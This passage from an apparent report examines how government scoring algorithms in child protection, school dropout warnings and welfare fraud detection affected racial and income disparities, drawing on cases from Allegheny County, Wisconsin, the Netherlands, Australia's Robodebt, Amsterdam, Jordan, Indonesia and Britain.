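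Unlike the Colorado tool, this one recommends an investigation by default if the score is above 17 and a child in the home is 16 or younger. Staff then need a supervisor's approval to close the report. A later version also recommends closing some low-scoring reports about older children. The investigators who visit families don't see the score.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019, before and after the tool was introduced. Before its introduction, staff investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving White children. After its introduction, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap narrowed from 6.4 points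 to about 3.3.

Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the default usually applies. The gap there shrank by about 65% and stayed smaller. Across all reports, the gap narrowed sharply when the tool was introduced but widened again in later years. This suggests that the default mattered more than the information in the score. Eiermann and colleagues found that staff in Douglas County, who had no such default, mostly gave reasons to dismiss high scores.

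For removals from home, the researchers could also use abuse reports as a control group. The county investigated every abuse report both before and after 2016, so the tool could not have affected which ones it investigated. The researchers subtracted the change in the racial gap for abuse reports from the change for neglect reports, which removed the influence of anything that affected both equally, such as a county-wide effort to keep Black families together. The gap in removals within three months fell by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, or 48%, though this is significant only at the 10% level. The decision to investigate has no such control group, so another change in 2016 could account for part of the narrower gap in investigations.

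Rittenhouse and colleagues also checked whether narrowing the gap had put children in danger. They counted a report as a miss if staff closed it and the county placed a child named in it in foster care within six months. The miss rate fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for reports involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for those involving White children. Both groups seem to have become safer by this measure, but the difference between them stayed at about 1.5 percentage points. The measure depends on the agency's own removal decisions, whereas the Colorado trial had hospital records.

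Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and disclose interests in a data consultancy. Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) quotes an earlier, less favourable analysis by the developers, which was unpublished and found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm on this disparity". The gap later widened, which may help explain why different analyses reach different conclusions. The 2026 result is credible enough to count as evidence, but researchers without ties to the tool should repeat the analysis.

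### Two studies with different baselines

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, seem to say the opposite, crediting the staff instead of the tool. They simulated a policy in which the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and closed all other reports. Their figures allow three comparisons:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
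|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the fall from 20 points to 9, which is the difference between the tool alone and staff who use it. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff with the tool to staff before it, and on that comparison Cheng's figures also show a narrower gap, down from 11.3 points to 9. Both findings can therefore be true. The gap would have widened if the county had followed the scores automatically, but it narrowed slightly when staff used them as one piece of information.

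The county calls the simulation hypothetical because it has never based decisions on the tool alone. The simulation also used the tool's first version, which partly predicted whether someone would report the child again. Still, the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off of 10 or higher that the researchers tried, so the result does not depend on using 15 as the cut-off.

The gap can narrow without the county investigating fewer Black families. In Cheng's figures, investigations rose by 9 percentage points for Black children and by 12 for White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues' simplest comparison, which starts in 2010 instead of 2015, implies a fall of about four points for reports involving Black children and almost no change for White children. The gap narrowed in both cases, but someone who objects to the number of Black families under investigation would judge them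 very differently.

### What staff, lawyers and families say

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 of the county's screening staff in 2021 to learn why they departed from the scores. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's use of public services. One caseworker said that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance, "because those people go to private therapists". The county disputes part of this, saying that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was linked to a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. A supervisor replied that other records associated with poverty could still raise the score.

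Staff also used facts the tool lacked. In one case the score was 20, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and a visit would achieve nothing. In another, a caseworker treated a score of 11 as low but recommended an investigation because the report combined drug use, young children, past truancy and untreated dental problems.

Most of the staff who discussed race said they did not base decisions on it, although five said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. These accounts could explain the smaller gap, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a newer version of the tool. Cheng and colleagues also found that the tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, but staff were often trying to judge something else, such as whether a child was in immediate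 danger.

The Associated Press reported that the tool flagged 32.5% of Black children for a "mandatory" investigation in its first years, compared with 20.8% of White children. Supervisors can override these flags, and Cheng and colleagues found that they did so for 21% of flagged children. The county confirmed that, for more than two years, a fault sometimes gave staff wrong scores.

The reporters could not identify any family that the tool had flagged, because court hearings are closed and the county doesn't tell parents their scores. The families' views therefore come second-hand. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, said some clients ask whether the county is watching them because they used public assistance, and she cannot tell them. The county once resisted a judge's demand for a family's score. Erin Dalton, who runs the county's human services department, worries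 that parents who knew their scores might stop seeking help. Of two Colorado counties with similar tools, Douglas County said it would share scores with families who asked, and Larimer County planned to share them if it adopted its tool.

Dalton's department was also considering adding private insurance data, which would give it more information about middle- and upper-income families. This could reduce the imbalance staff complain about, but it would do so by extending surveillance to more families. None of the Allegheny studies measured whether the tool changed the gap between richer and poorer families.

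Other governments have drawn different conclusions from the dispute. Oregon stopped using one tool and California abandoned plans for another, partly over concerns about race. The federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief in March 2026 on the "opportunities" of such models, as the think tank FREOPP notes.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

About 90% of Wisconsin's students finish high school in the expected four years, but the gap between groups is among the largest in the United States. In 2019–20, more than 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. The state's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012, partly to reduce such gaps. Each year it estimates how likely every public-school student in grades 5 to 8 is to graduate on time. It uses more than 40 facts, including test scores, race, sex, family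 income and the make-up of the school. School counsellors mainly use the results to decide which new students need attention when they start high school.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied nearly a decade of records on more than 200,000 students. The system ranked students well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk. But a teacher who took the high-risk label to mean that a student would not graduate on time would usually be wrong.

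The predictions were more accurate for non-White students than for White students, but the researchers warn that the pattern of errors could have placed White students ahead of non-White students who were equally likely to drop out. They found a similar problem for students who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, the study's marker of low family income, so even an accurate system can direct help away from poorer students.

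Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped students by comparing those just above and just below the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose the system labels students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating is below 80%. Students at 79.9% and 80.1% are almost identical, but only those at 79.9% get the label. If they graduate more often, the likely reason is the attention that came with the label.

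The high-risk label raised the likelihood of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be worthwhile or zero. The method measures the effect only near the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about students at the greatest risk. Restricting the analysis to schools that actively used the system did not make the result clearer.

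Two randomised trials of other warning systems were also discouraging. In one, covering 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change. The other, a two-year trial in 41 schools, had similar results.

### When the school tells you almost as much as the student

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income. Adding students' test scores, absences and disciplinary records made it only slightly better at finding future dropouts. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that, once a student's school is known, individual records add little to the prediction. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

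The small loss of accuracy may not matter, depending on how the help works. Suppose tutoring raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate. Tutoring 1,000 such students then produces 50 more graduates, whether their average chance of graduating was 70% or 80%. Schools only need to avoid tutoring students who would graduate anyway, and choosing the right districts does that well enough. This is a practical example of the theory that favours helping whole groups when inequality between them is high.

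The argument is weaker if some help works only for students in serious trouble, because counsellors would then need to identify those students. Perdomo and colleagues also caution against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

### Finding need and having a service that meets it

Wisconsin's system identifies at-risk students but doesn't provide any support for them. The department recommends that schools start with the high-risk group, and it has provided training and online guidance because schools found the scores difficult to use. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may still lack the guidance and resources to help these students effectively. They argue that the main obstacle is unequal access to well-resourced schools and neighbourhoods, which better identification of students will not remove.

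Los Angeles offers money and a case manager to the people its model flags, so each part of the process can be improved separately. Assume, optimistically, that enrolment reduces homelessness by 14%. If staff contact 1,000 people, 31% of whom would otherwise become homeless, and enrol 21% of them, they prevent about nine cases. With a much better model, 40% of those contacted would be future cases, and the same enrolment rate would prevent about 12. Enrolling 35% of the people on the existing list, as staff now do, would prevent about 15.

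The number of places limits the programme further. It serves about 700 households a year, while the 2019 list contained 10,672 people. Offering the service to everyone on a list that size would cost about $131 million at current prices, compared with the $8.6 million the county spent in 2023–24.

In Allegheny County, the immediate result of a high score is an investigation, which can lead to services at home or to the removal of a child. According to the tool's documentation, an investigation may harm a family but may also be the way to get better services. Rittenhouse and colleagues did not know how large those costs and benefits were, or whether they differed by race. The county investigates Black families at a higher rate, which gives them more of a benefit if investigations mostly bring help and more of a burden if they mostly bring intrusion and separation. A county could reduce that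 burden by offering help without first opening an investigation.

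## Investigations of systems that harmed the people they scored

In Allegheny County, a high score can lead to services for a family as well as an investigation. Welfare agencies also score people to find payments that may be wrong, and the people those systems flag usually face questions, delays or debts. Most of the evidence on these systems comes from official inquiries, regulators, human rights groups and journalists, and much of it was produced after people had complained.

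### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch state helps parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority ran it. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators and was trained on past correct and incorrect applications.

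One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch citizenship, which Amnesty considered racial profiling (DutchNews, 2021). Low income was another major risk indicator, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, so the people under most suspicion included those least able to repay.

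The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Its model was trained to spot incorrect applications, so it could not distinguish fraud, such as inventing a child, from a mistake, such as miscounting childcare hours.

Not all of these accusations can be attributed to the model. BTW Media stresses that selecting a file was separate from making the final decision, and that officials also used nationality in other ways, including to choose groups of people for checks. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes a parliamentary inquiry that found the government had acted illegally while MPs and the press stirred up alarm about fraud. The inquiry warned that this could happen again.

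The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. DutchNews (2022) reports that the regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, and later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that covered more than childcare benefit. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax authority told the regulator that it had stopped using nationality in the model and had deleted its dual nationality records by mid-2020. These changes removed one source of discrimination but did not address the authority's harsh treatment of parents suspected of fraud, which had to be corrected separately.

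### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, the common name for Australia's Income Compliance Program, was a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It began as a pilot in early 2015, ran under several names until late 2019, and involved no machine learning. According to Services Australia, the agency responsible, staff compared the income people had reported with tax office records. Where the two differed without explanation, the agency spread the tax office's figure evenly over time and used that average to calculate a debt.

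Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. Her yearly earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the average implies she was entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. The agency would demand A$6,500 from her, although she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing. Casual and seasonal workers face this problem much more often than people with steady salaries.

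*Accountability and justice*, which called for a public inquiry, estimates that the agency raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The agency pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

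Some people could not answer the agency's letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Markers on vulnerable people's files should have exempted them or brought them extra help, but the markers often lapsed and staff applied them inconsistently. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued.

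According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the scheme was under heavy criticism by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped raising debts solely from averages. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. The inquiry's commissioner called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". SBS reported that the commission recommended higher welfare payments instead of a compensation scheme, which it considered too complex to set up.

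### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried to avoid discriminating against vulnerable groups when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city also wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is unusually informative because the city gave the reporters its code and ran their tests on its confidential data.

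The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them a legally protected trait such as sex or race. Its design let staff see how each fact affected the score. Investigators could ask applicants with high scores for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, but a high score did not lead to automatic rejection.

The city trained the model on past investigations, using a label that recorded whether an application had been worth investigating. It admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The table shows how the first version treated applicants with and without Dutch citizenship:

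| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and on Dutch applicants on the last. These figures imply that the label marked about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants as worth investigating. No imperfect model could equalise all four measures with base rates that far apart. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

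It then adjusted the training data to give more weight to applicants from Western countries who had needed investigation and to those from non-Western countries who had not. People with non-Western nationality had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, and the adjustment nearly eliminated that gap on old applications. But it also widened an existing gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

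From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all new applications. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The city shelved the model that November.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. For example, a model might flag 60% of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flag 25% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications need investigating, it flags 300 correctly and 125 wrongly. If only 70 need it, the same model flags 42 correctly and about 233 wrongly, so the share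 of flags that are wrong rises from 29% to 85%. Raising the cut-off would have reduced this problem, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction. Three months of applications may also have been too few to measure differences between groups precisely.

The ordinary process that Amsterdam kept after ending the pilot was also biased. When the city examined it, it found that staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, and applicants with only Dutch nationality apparently more often than non-Dutch ones.

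### Poor families whom aid formulas left out

A formula for distributing aid can harm people even if it isn't used to accuse anyone. In 2019, with World Bank support, Jordan launched Takaful, a cash programme that pays families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre. Officials first screen out families that fail basic eligibility rules. An algorithm then ranks the rest using 57 indicators, including household size and ownership of cars, livestock and businesses (Toh and Braunschweiger, 2023, *Jordan*).

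Human Rights Watch interviewed applicants, recipients and officials and concluded that the ranking denied support to people in hardship. AP (2023) cites owners of modest businesses as an example. A family that sells vegetables from an old van owns a vehicle and a business, so a formula may rank it as better off than a family with neither, even in a month when the family earns nothing from the van.

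The World Bank replied that the programme had been a lifeline for Jordan's poorest people (Texas Public Radio (2023)). Both accounts could be right, because a programme can reach many of the poorest families and still miss others. Interviews can show how the formula excluded particular families, but estimating its exclusion error would require a household survey.

Indonesia's new national household register, DTSEN, has drawn similar complaints on a much larger scale. It places households in ten groups, or deciles, from poorest to richest. The Jakarta Post (2026) points out that a decile is a ranking, not an income, so a family's position depends on other families' circumstances as well as its own.

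The government had good reason to replace its old lists. Its National Economic Council reported in 2025 that 45% of people receiving social assistance were ineligible (Maruf and Siwi, 2025). *Who gets help and why* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that officials began checking 12 million recipients and removed 1.9 million, which led people who blamed errors in the system to protest. Updates to the register also removed 18.3 million people from subsidised health insurance, according to The PRAKARSA's *Wrong Target, Wrong Priority*, although the government offered to reactivate cover in some cases.

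Many of those removals may have been correct. The social affairs ministry said more than 15 million people in the richer deciles, or with no decile, still had subsidised insurance while some vulnerable people had none. It blamed the errors partly on limited field checks (ANTARA). The number of removals does not show how many poor people lost cover by mistake.

Misclassified households continued to complain in 2026. Maharda (2026), in *Getting social assistance targeting right*, treats these complaints as a reason to refine the register rather than abandon it. The government has set aside almost 7 trillion rupiah for the register and an economic census (Nugraha, 2026, *The Government Provides Rp7 Trillion to BPS to Refine The Decile Data*).

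The same register can also help officials find people without insurance. In East Nusa Tenggara province, 91% of the 379,592 elderly people in the poorest four deciles had subsidised insurance, according to ANTARA (2026), which leaves about 34,000 without it. That figure omits any poor people whom the register wrongly ranks above those deciles.

### What Britain is testing

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. An advance is an early payment to someone who cannot wait for the first regular one. A staff member reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay.

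DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is the department's published bias check, covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged different groups and how often staff then refused the flagged requests. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group:

| Group | Comparison group | Flagged by the model | Flagged requests that staff refused |
|---|---|---|---|
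| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers it a good sign when both figures are above 1 or both are below it. The figures did not match in this way for non-UK nationals and some older age groups, so the department promised to retrain the model. It still judged that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination.

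The gap by nationality looks more serious under Amsterdam's measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged. If the model flags 20 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and staff refuse six of them, the published ratios imply that it would flag about 45 of every 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals and staff would refuse 13. About 32 non-UK nationals per 1,000 would then face a needless check, compared with 14 UK nationals, which would be a large disparity by Amsterdam's measure.

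The check did not cover race, because too few of the people flagged had answered the department's equality questions. It also counted a refusal by staff as proof that the model was right, although staff can be wrong. But the department mixes some low-risk requests in with the flagged ones without telling staff which are which, so a high score cannot sway their decision.

An earlier check, from February 2024, had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public saw it only after a freedom of information request (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). A citizens' rights watchdog looked into concerns about nationality and closed the case in August 2026 without further action (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)).

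The model's direct benefits have been small. The department's top official told MPs that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The department estimated fraud and error on advances at between zero and £60 million for 2024–25 alone.

The department's Targeted Case Reviews check whether existing Universal Credit payments are correct, and staff have looked at more than a million cases (DWP). In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these cases (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024)). By November 2026 it was testing an AI model to help choose them, with staff still making all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

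UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's latest official answer on the subject, from 22 October. An MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The minister said the department did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group. That is compatible with the November test, since a review checks whether a payment is correct and need not become a fraud investigation. The 2025 bias check covers only advances, so it does not show how a model for reviews would treat different groups. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect these reviews to cover millions of claimants in the coming years.

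### Why scandals do not give a rate of harm

Investigators usually look where they suspect harm, so a list of scandals cannot show what proportion of scoring systems hurt people. It could overstate that proportion, because systems that work without trouble attract little attention, or understate it, because many agencies never check for harm. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

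Even a thorough inquiry into one system may not show whether the previous method was better. The Dutch inquiry found that officials had treated parents unlawfully, but comparing the model with human selection would require knowing how many innocent parents staff would have picked without it. Amsterdam could make that comparison for its first model because it had also measured errors in its ordinary process. Indonesia's old lists included many ineligible people, but a count of complaints cannot show whether the new register misses more poor households than those lists did.

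### How these cases differ from the helpful ones

Los Angeles uses its predictions to offer people money and a case manager. Someone flagged by mistake can decline, whereas a Dutch parent flagged by mistake could end up owing thousands of euros. But a system that only offers help can still be unfair, as the American health-cost algorithm was when it passed over many sick Black patients for extra care. Colorado's child-protection score could contribute to an unwelcome investigation, yet children there seem to have become safer.

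The burden of an error can fall on the agency or on the person it scored. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove debts that the agency had calculated from incomplete information, so a careless calculation had little consequence for the agency. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* describes how Britain shifted some of the burden back to the agency when it stopped routinely suspending claims that its model had flagged. The median delay for a flagged advance that staff approve is now one day. Useful programmes can also leave poor people to bear the consequences of mistakes, as Togo's did with the many whom its phone model missed.

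The Dutch model predicted which forms were incorrect, but officials were looking for fraud, and Robodebt used average income even though entitlement depended on income at the time. In re-analyses of the health tool and of American tax audits, replacing a mismatched label reduced the racial disparity. A poor label does less damage when the people using the tool have other information and the authority to disregard the score, as child-protection staff in Colorado had.

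People need to know about a mistake before they can get it corrected. Britain's department says it tells people when it has made an automated decision and how to ask for a human review (Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025)). But staff make the final decision on advances, so a claimant might never learn that a model had flagged the request. Indonesians can object through an app, a hotline or WhatsApp, but they have to send evidence such as photographs of their house and possessions (ANTARA). Indonesia's Ombudsman found that some people in one district wrongly believed that village governments or local offices set the deciles, which could lead them to complain to the wrong office.

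A right of appeal can even increase inequality, as it did with Cook County's property taxes. In Australia, people who won at a tribunal could escape their own debts, but the agency kept using averaging on everyone else. The correction that helped most people came in 2020, when the government cancelled the debts without requiring each person to prove the error.

Amsterdam tested its model on old applications before using it, compared its performance with that of its staff, and stopped when the live results were bad, so any harm was limited to a three-month pilot. Robodebt also began as a pilot, but the government expanded it and kept it running for three years after heavy public criticism began. A trial protects people only if officials measure the harm and are prepared to end the scheme if they find it. Testing on past records is not enough, because Amsterdam's adjusted model had looked fair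 on old applications and its new biases appeared only when the city used it on new applicants.
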